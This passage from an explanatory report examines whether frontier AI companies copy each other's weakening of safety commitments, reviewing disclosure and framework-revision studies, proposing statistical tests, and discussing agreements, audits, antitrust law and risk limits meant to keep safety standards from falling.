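An outsider sees both firms cut two weeks in every case. But to know whether holding one firm to its old standard would help the others, a regulator needs the last column, which depends on *b*.

An event that affected only one company could separate that company's influence on its rivals from pressures that all of them face. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. If rivals had then changed their safeguards, the suspension might have been the reason. But the government soon placed similar restrictions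 on an OpenAI model, so rivals had as much reason to respond to the government as to Anthropic's absence from the market.

Researchers can sometimes overcome these problems with decades of records on hundreds of firms. But only twelve AI developers had published a safety framework by late 2026, and the oldest framework was three years old.

### How AI risk disclosures spread

The closest thing to a test of contagion concerns what companies tell investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe material risks in regular filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether those filings warn of the harms that companies' AI systems later cause. As a further check, it examines whether companies start disclosing a type of AI risk because other companies already do.

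Researchers recorded which of 24 types of AI risk each company disclosed in every quarter from 2016 to the third quarter of 2026. Between 240 and 316 companies had a current filing in any given quarter. If companies learn from early disclosers, disclosure of each risk should spread gradually after the first company discloses it. If they respond to a common shock, they should start disclosing most risks at about the same time, regardless of when each was first disclosed.

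The first disclosures came from Tesla, which warned in early 2016 about people relying too much on its driver-assistance systems, and Microsoft, which disclosed five other types of risk in August 2018, including discrimination and false information. At the end of 2022, each of Microsoft's five risks still appeared in the filings of at most 5% of companies.

The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release in November, to 46% two years later and 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing a new type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies began disclosing these risks together after ChatGPT's release and did not learn them from the first disclosers.

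The design is good because the first disclosures came at different times, before the wave in which companies disclosed at about the same time. A study that began in 2022 might have found many companies disclosing a risk soon after a competitor did and mistaken this for copying.

Copying may still have helped spread disclosures once the wave began. The first quarter of 2024 accounted for 27% of all the occasions on which companies disclosed new risks, more than the shock alone would lead one to expect. The researchers call this quarter the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT, but many companies had already filed annual reports in early 2023. Companies that waited until 2024 could have read what their rivals wrote in 2023.

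Only 6% of the 972 occasions followed an incident of the same type at the company itself within the previous year, but 98% followed one at another company. Incidents elsewhere were so frequent that their timing could not show whether companies learned from them.

These results are weak evidence about whether AI developers copy each other's safety margins, because adding a paragraph to a filing costs almost nothing, while keeping a classifier or delaying a launch can cost a great deal. The study also left out companies that did not file with the regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should bring it into future data. The method is more useful than the result because it begins with predictions of what copying and a common shock would each look like.

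### What companies changed in their frameworks

Companies' written policies are the best record of how their safety commitments have changed. The 710 commitments Zhu traced come from a larger collection of 43 files from twelve developers. Companies had replaced nine of those files without changing the version label. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions.

Zhu counted 230 of the 306 changes (75%) as weakenings, including commitments that companies moved to another document or to non-binding recommendations. Companies also added 173 commitments. The table lists the twelve revisions in date order.

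| Date of new version | Company | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | 57 | 47 (82%) | 22 |
| February 2025 | xAI | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 |
| August 2025 | xAI | 27 | 17 (63%) | 7 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 (74%) | 8 |
| December 2025 | xAI | 4 | 1 (25%) | 5 |
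| February 2026 | Microsoft | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 60 | 56 (93%) | 26 |
| April 2026 | Meta | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 |
| June 2026 | xAI | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 |
| July 2026 | Naver | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |

Most changes were weakenings in nine revisions. The exceptions were xAI's December 2025 revision, Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, and Meta's. The overall share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so no single company produced the result.

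The 75% figure can mislead because it excludes added commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, only 48% of all the changes were weakenings. But the 48% probably understates the weakening, since a company can add many small commitments while dropping an important one. In one revision, Meta added 57 commitments but also changed its rule for models at its "high" risk level from not releasing them to deploying them with mitigations. This change counts the same as a minor one in both percentages, so a measure of accepted safety margins would have to weight commitments by importance.

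Zhu also relied on Claude models for both the first coding and all the independent repeats. Three repeat runs agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments and classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakening, compared with 85% under Zhu's own codes. All three sets of codes therefore showed mostly weakening, but Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. Anthropic's models were also judging Anthropic's policy and its rivals'. There is no sign that this favoured any company, but human coders would be a better check.

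*Silent Revision* doesn't test whether one company's revision affected another's. Even with no rivals, a company might write ambitious first drafts and then drop whatever it couldn't carry out. The dates in the table can't settle the question either. All eleven revisions after the first came within six months of a rival's revision that mostly weakened its commitments, but almost any date after October 2024 would have too. The incidents in the disclosure study raised the same difficulty.

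Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise in February 2026 looks like a better test, because critics had feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks within two months, and each weakened fewer than half of the existing commitments it changed. This is slight evidence against the critics' fear. But Meta did weaken its rule on releasing high-risk models, and both companies may have written most of their drafts before Anthropic's announcement.

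### Pause pledges in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies for the summer 2026 edition of its index. The experts included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, computer scientists who have warned about advanced AI, and Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Five of the nine companies answered a survey the staff sent them.

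The experts graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The finding most relevant to a ratchet is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

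The pledges are in public documents, so readers can check this finding without trusting the panel's judgement. The claim about Anthropic's influence is harder to accept as stated. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise, so Anthropic's retreat can't have caused that change. It could have influenced Meta's revision in April 2026, but the index doesn't test this.

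The grades are less reliable than the finding on pledges. The institute can't verify companies' claims and says crucial practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, are rarely public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls.

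OpenAI and xAI received lower grades than in the winter 2025 edition, while Meta's grade rose. These changes are not a reliable measure of contagion between firms, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. A grade could therefore change even if the company's practices stayed the same.

### A study that could test for contagion

A better study would track four outcomes at each company every month. With twelve companies and the 39 months from September 2023 to November 2026, it would have at most 468 firm-months of data.

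| Outcome | Measurement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Days between testers' first access to a near-final model and its launch | Press reports and occasional company statements | The starting date for most models |
| System-card delay | Days between launch and publication of the system card | Public dates for most releases | A common standard for what a card must contain |
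| Safeguard strength | Success of the same misuse attempts against every model | Companies' own tests, which differ | A common test, run when each model came out |
| Framework changes | Commitments weakened, strengthened or added | Zhu's corpus | Independent human coding, and evidence of whether practice changed |

Testing time is the most important of these and the hardest to get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt existing ones or rerun failed tests. Going from five weeks to three could therefore limit testing much more than going from ten to eight. The study should also record when a company starts using a model widely inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad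 internal use, so comparing test dates only with the public launch would make the testing look earlier than it was.

The delay between a model's release and its system card is easier to measure but less informative. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers reported 87% of their evaluations of social effects, such as bias, when they released the model. The other 13% (191 results) came later and tended to be more thorough. Most delays would therefore be zero, and a long one might reflect a more careful report. The study should probably also record whether a company published dangerous-capability results before launch.

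Researchers would have to start measuring safeguards now, because they can't test models that companies have already withdrawn. They could run the same set of harmful and legitimate requests against every new model on the day it comes out, to distinguish a safer model from one that simply refuses more.

#### Comparing the months around a rival's release

An event study compares what happened shortly before and after each of many similar events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) did this with share prices around 29 releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Shares that usually rise and fall with the AI sector did better than other shares around those dates. A study of safety practices could reuse these release dates for at least part of the period it covers.

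Share prices react within days, but a company may take months to change its testing, and by then other rivals will have released models too. If five companies each launch four models a year, each firm sees a rival's launch about every three weeks. The six weeks before and after one launch would contain three or four others.

The study should use only releases in which a rival visibly lowered or raised its safety standards. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in spring 2025 would count as lowering them, and Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4 that May would count as raising them. Researchers should choose the releases before they look at how other companies responded, or they may pick the ones that suit their theory.

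#### Estimating the chance of a cut

A hazard model estimates the chance that something happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. Here, it would estimate the chance that a company weakens a safeguard or commitment, using two equations:

ln(chance of a cut) = company's usual tendency + *c* × rivals' recent cuts + *d* × rivals' recent improvements + other influences

ln(chance of an improvement) = company's usual tendency + *e* × rivals' recent cuts + *f* × rivals' recent improvements + other influences

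"Recent" could mean the previous six months, and the other influences would include new laws, public incidents and the company's own new capabilities. Suppose a company normally has a 3% chance of making a cut in any month. If *c* is 0.69, one recent cut by a rival doubles that to about 6%. If *f* is 0.1, one recent improvement by a rival raises the chance of an improvement by only about a tenth. Cuts and improvements have separate coefficients because there is a ratchet only if *c* is larger than *f*, and a single coefficient for all of rivals' changes would not show that difference.

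The usual way to account for common shocks is to let every month have its own effect on all companies. This doesn't work with a handful of equally weighted rivals. Suppose the industry has made three recent cuts, one of them by company A. A's rivals have made two cuts, while the rivals of a company that made none have made three. Once the model accounts for the industry's total, the only remaining difference is A's own cut. The coefficient *c* would then measure how a company's own past cuts affect its next one, rather than how its rivals' cuts do.

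Researchers can avoid this by giving close rivals more weight, as the emissions researchers did by counting only nearby garages. A cut in safety practices by Anthropic should matter more to OpenAI, which sells similar products to similar customers, than to Naver in South Korea. If companies respond equally to close and distant rivals, a common shock is the more likely explanation.

#### Checking against false dates

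The researchers should also repeat the analysis with placebo dates, moving each rival's cut to a random month. If the placebo dates often produce effects as large as the real ones, the original result is weak evidence that one firm's cuts affect another's. Allmendinger and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of harms to society, such as disinformation, before they occurred, but they actually disclosed 1%.

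Another check is whether a company's safety cuts today correlate with a rival's later cuts. OpenAI can't copy a cut that Anthropic hasn't yet made or announced, so a strong correlation would point to shared pressure, unless OpenAI had expected the cut.

Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions often leave out weakened commitments, which suggests another test for copying. Rivals are more likely to notice a weakening that a company announces than one buried in a long document. If copying drives the changes, announced weakenings should spread more than unannounced ones. If companies are all reacting to the same pressure, announcement should make no difference.

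### How little a dozen firms can show

Most of the 468 firm-months would contain no change, so the number of cuts matters more than the number of months. Zhu's corpus has nine revisions that mostly weakened existing commitments, and one of those made only a single change.

Suppose researchers found a better definition of a rival's cut, so that only half of all firm-months followed one. With no contagion, four or five of the nine cuts would fall in those months. At least eight would have to fall there for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a rival's cut doubled the chance that a company makes its own, the study would detect the effect only about 14% of the time. The effect would have to be roughly tenfold for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

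The study would need about 55 cuts to detect a doubling that reliably. The nine cuts came over 21 months, so at that pace, reaching 55 would take more than ten years. Over that time, the companies and the technology would change so much that an average over the whole period might not describe any part of it.

Testing time would give researchers more data, because every release provides a measurement and even a change of a few days is informative. The leading companies would only have to publish the date when testers first received each near-final model. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies about outside testing in its survey and could also ask for that date, although four of the nine companies didn't respond in 2026.

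Internal company documents could also be more informative than the statistics. A memo showing that executives dropped a test because a named rival had released without it, and would otherwise have kept it, would be strong evidence of contagion in that one case. The internal accounts of Google's response to ChatGPT come closest to this so far. Such documents usually become public through lawsuits or leaks, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

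### Results that would confirm or refute a ratchet

Any one of the tests above could mislead, so a convincing case for a ratchet needs several results together.

| Finding | If there is a ratchet | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Cuts follow rivals' cuts but do not precede them | Companies cut together, or future cuts "predict" present ones |
| Which rivals matter | Close rivals' visible cuts have the most effect | Distant rivals' or unannounced cuts matter just as much |
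| Direction | Companies copy cuts more readily than improvements | They copy both equally, or copy improvements more |
| Recovery | Standards stay low after the original reason for the cut has gone | Standards return about as quickly as they fell |

If the first three findings fit a ratchet but standards recover quickly, the industry has a race to the bottom rather than a ratchet. If companies copy improvements at least as readily as cuts and standards recover quickly, the ratchet explanation is wrong, even though companies influence each other. Finding no effect would be much weaker evidence, because a study of nine cuts could easily miss an effect even if rivals' cuts had doubled the risk of another company making one. To refute contagion, researchers would need enough data to rule out effects that large.

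Recovery of safety standards after a cut is the hardest effect to measure, because the original reason for the cut has to go away first. Competition among AI companies has been fierce ever since they began publishing safety frameworks, so the delays of late 2026 may offer the first chance to observe it. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their stricter controls, researchers could track whether Meta and Google DeepMind restore the pause pledges they weakened, and how long that takes.

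## Agreements and rules to keep standards from falling

It may take years to find out whether AI companies copy each other's safety cuts, but companies and governments are already deciding how to prevent it. An agreement between companies can reduce what a careful company loses to careless rivals. A rule with fixed limits can also stop companies from judging what is safe by what their rivals do.

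### What makes cooperation likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, treated careful AI development as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful. The researchers asked why drug companies, which also profit from launching early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay more of the cost of unsafe products.

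In their analysis, companies cooperate if each keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and they can still compete on everything else. Five conditions make a company more likely to do this:

- It is confident that its rivals will be careful too.
- It expects to gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- It would lose little by being careful alone.
- It would gain little by cutting corners alone.
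- It expects to lose heavily if everyone cuts corners.

Suppose a company's payoff is *a* if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will be careful, it should be careful itself when *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*. The payoffs in the table are invented, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

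| Situation | Both careful (*a*) | Careful alone (*b*) | Cuts corners alone (*c*) | Both cut corners (*d*) | Trust needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 2 | 12 | 5 | No amount is enough |
| Customers and recruits punish a company that cuts corners alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | Over 60% |
| A careful company can stop soon after its rival cuts corners | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5 | Over 33% |
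| A law fines every company that cuts corners | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | None |

Of the three changes, only the fine makes cutting corners less attractive when every company does it, because customers and recruits then have no better company to turn to.

Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation on safety more likely. Companies can correct false beliefs about how opposed their interests are, work together on safety research, open their development to outside scrutiny, and reward high standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware. They think openness works best in small steps, with each company revealing a little more as the others do, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step.

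Trust can also collapse, because a company that stops trusting a rival gives the rival a reason to stop trusting it. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend some forgiveness, so that one misread launch doesn't end the cooperation. They admit that their model assumes companies decide deliberately whether to be careful. An agreement may do little about the gradual drift Rasmussen described, because a company that doesn't notice its standards falling will believe it is keeping its word.

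### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can promise to be as careful as its rivals, as Anthropic has done by committing to match its competitors' overall safety. It can also promise to be careful but include a clause that releases it from the promise if a rival is careless, as OpenAI does in its framework.

A matching promise obliges a company to follow its rivals' safety improvements, while a release clause lets it follow their cuts. The two would lead to the same conduct if companies could see everything their rivals did, but they differ when companies can't. Suppose a company can prove what a rival is doing only three times in ten. A matching promise then obliges it to follow only three of every ten improvements, and a release clause that requires the same proof lets it follow only three of every ten cuts. Poor information therefore weakens a matching promise but makes a strict release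 clause safer. If the clause lets a company act on mere suspicion, the company can use poor information as an excuse to cut its own standards.

A sensible policy would require stronger evidence to lower a standard than to raise one, but Anthropic's policy tends to do the opposite.

A promise is also more likely to take effect if it depends on fewer rivals being careful. In the earlier example with four competitors, a promise that required only three of them to make a convincing case for their safety would have an 82% chance of taking effect, compared with 41% if it required all four. But the fourth company could then remain careless and gain ground on the others.

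*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others all pause the relevant work and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. A developer would no longer fall behind because it tested thoroughly and found a problem. But its rivals would have to pause because of a result they had not seen for themselves and had a strong incentive to dispute, which is a good argument for the shared auditor.

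### Checking on rivals

Both kinds of promise depend on knowing what rivals do. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, uses the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to show how hard this can be. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's September essay takes the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

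Someone therefore has to monitor companies from inside, and Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same continuing access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. This could make pacing easier to sustain, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that it becomes harder the longer companies can hide new capabilities.

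Evaluators could reassure a company's rivals without revealing trade secrets by publishing answers to a few questions agreed in advance, such as whether the company had completed the ten weeks of testing it promised. An evaluator might hesitate to publish a bad answer if the company could then end its access. The agreement should therefore require the company to announce any decision to end access, which rivals could treat as a bad answer.

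### What companies agreed to in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, but it doesn't commit them or its signatories to anything. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies when he reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the total later passed 1,300. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

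The letter showed companies that many of their rivals' staff shared their worries, and Askell and colleagues think this knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. The letter also prompted more specific proposals. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

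Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

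Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's, which was "Dario is right", endorsed the whole plan. It isn't surprising that the companies started with evaluators, since a company can admit them without waiting for anyone else and need not slow down much to do so.

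Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China while it slows down, partly by restricting exports of advanced chips. The New Indian Express column compares this plan with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the outcome closest to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. In the model, this danger ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence about AI accidents with Beijing deserves more than the one sentence the columnist found about it in Amodei's essay.

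On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method.

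Under the accord, auditors will assess whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is the accord's weakest point, because a company that halves its testing and carries out the shorter tests perfectly would pass. The accord therefore protects against sloppiness but not against a falling standard. The signatories could still agree on a minimum, since they also promised to meet regularly to set standards.

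Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed or set penalties, so in his model each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits made safety research more productive, the labs would race harder and lose 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

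| Pledge | Who made it | What they agreed to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Over 1,300 employees | Nothing; they asked the government to act | Whether anyone acts |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's | Speed of development |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Run and check controls, work with an auditor, appoint a board committee | Minimum standards, penalties and speed |

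In November, Amodei's second essay turned from voluntary steps to legislation, which he proposes should cover at least risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and pacing. He also opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example draws rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He doesn't think the better practices justify the race, because he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate".

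### Which agreements could break competition law

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as price fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four concerns for AI companies: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. The ratings below are rough judgements of how these concerns apply to safety agreements.

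| Agreement between companies | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks and accident reports | Low | Nobody limits what they sell |
| Set a common minimum for testing | Low to moderate | It could keep out smaller rivals |
| Tell each other launch dates and training plans | High | The information is commercially sensitive |
| Limit how fast each company improves its models | Highest | It resembles an agreement to limit output |

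AI companies that agreed to slow down could not easily defend the agreement by arguing that racing is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that type of argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that antitrust law doesn't allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful.

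Joint research and standard-setting carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying projects of both kinds are judged under the rule of reason, but he also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise antitrust concerns. In 2000 the government issued broader guidelines, which recognised that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but it withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked that year for guidance on which forms of safety coordination are legal. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from collaborating, even if they would probably win.

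EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that bring enough technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

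The carmakers had agreed on a ceiling for a protective measure. An exemption for AI companies should therefore let them agree on minimum safeguards but still prohibit agreements not to exceed them. Speed limits are harder to classify because they require more caution but also restrict how good a product can become.

Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on limits to the pace of progress. A law that set the limit directly would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Competitors can also generally lobby together for such a law without violating American antitrust law.

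### Whether cooperation protects incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep out challengers. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, a column in The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Gan's model partly supports the suspicion. He chooses the common rule that earns the labs the most in total, without counting their customers' interests. If all the labs obey it, their order of arrival also stays the same. A uniform speed limit could therefore help today's leaders keep their positions.

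Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small firms. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and also meet a size threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Exemptions can also weaken safety, because a small company that releases a dangerous model gives larger ones a reason to relax their own standards. It would therefore be better to exempt small firms from paperwork than from limits on dangerous capabilities.

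A speed limit also doesn't have to preserve the leaders' advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader holds back. A law could do the same by limiting only companies at the frontier. Leading companies that supported such a law would have a good answer to Stigler, because they would be giving up part of their lead.

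### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear companies faced a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. The institute's inspection teams include staff from other companies. It rates each plant and lets chief executives compare their plants with their peers'. Through the institute, a careful company can press a careless one to improve, instead of only having a reason to copy it.

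Peer pressure sometimes failed. The institute spent years urging the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve it, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism of the managers to the company's board, and the top executives left.

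Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear institute with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry that experts generally consider less successful. They suggest that the institute may have done better because of its agreement with the regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties. In one study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants owned by Responsible Care members increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

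Nuclear companies also had less to lose by cooperating than AI companies do. Most had regional monopolies, so they could let a visitor from another utility see the control room without losing customers. Anthropic would take a much greater risk by letting OpenAI's engineers inspect its training methods. Independent evaluators could do the inspecting instead, but no American regulator yet has the power to shut down an AI model as the Commission could shut down a reactor. The closest thing the AI industry has to the nuclear institute is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information about safety. Felstead notes that the forum has published very few details of how this works.

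### Limits that don't depend on rivals

A fixed risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, regardless of what other companies have released. The threshold would have to apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, because a company that only judges its models against a fixed baseline can still relax its safeguards when a rival does.

The AI Futures Project has described a stricter system, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In its worked example, from which Gan took his starting figures, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In Gan's model, a moderate limit on research at all three labs, which delays the most advanced AI by at most 12 months, lowers the chance to 47%, compared with 57% when one lab almost stops its research alone.

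A risk limit on each model doesn't keep total risk from rising as companies release more models. Twenty releases in a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, could add up to a chance of almost 4%. A regulator could instead limit the total risk for the whole industry and give each company a share. It would also have to count the harm that models could do in combination.

A limit on the industry's total risk would reward recklessness unless each company had its own share. Without shares, a careless company could use up most of the allowance, and the regulator would have to tighten the rules for everyone else. With shares, the regulator could order the careless company to withdraw its model, unless the company had already published the weights. If it had, the danger would remain, and the regulator would have to accept a higher total or demand more from careful companies. The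 regulator would therefore need to act before a company published the weights of a dangerous model.

Numerical risk limits are the hardest part, because experts disagree so widely about the chance of an attack that a limit of 0.2% may be impossible to enforce. Regulators could instead limit something they can measure, such as the share of novices who complete a dangerous task with the model's help, or require a minimum number of weeks of outside testing. These rules would need regular review as models changed, and reviewers would have to justify a weaker limit with evidence about the danger, not by pointing to what competitors had done.

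Outside audits could enforce either kind of limit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, as the FAA can with aircraft.

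Audits are much less effective if a company can release a model before the auditors finish. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed framework that would make companies submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, before release. The Center could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. If the Center had two teams that each needed six weeks per model, it could test about 17 models a year. If five developers each launched four models a year, at least three would be released before their tests were finished, and more would if launches came close together, as they did in November 2026. If developers had to wait for the tests, they would have a reason to help pay for more testers.

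Auditors can also compete in ways that lower standards. Garages in New York passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more rivals nearby, and an AI company that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. A team including the economist Esther Duflo tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat by assigning auditors to factories at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, but few teams are qualified to do the work, and many of them depend on the AI companies for access to models.
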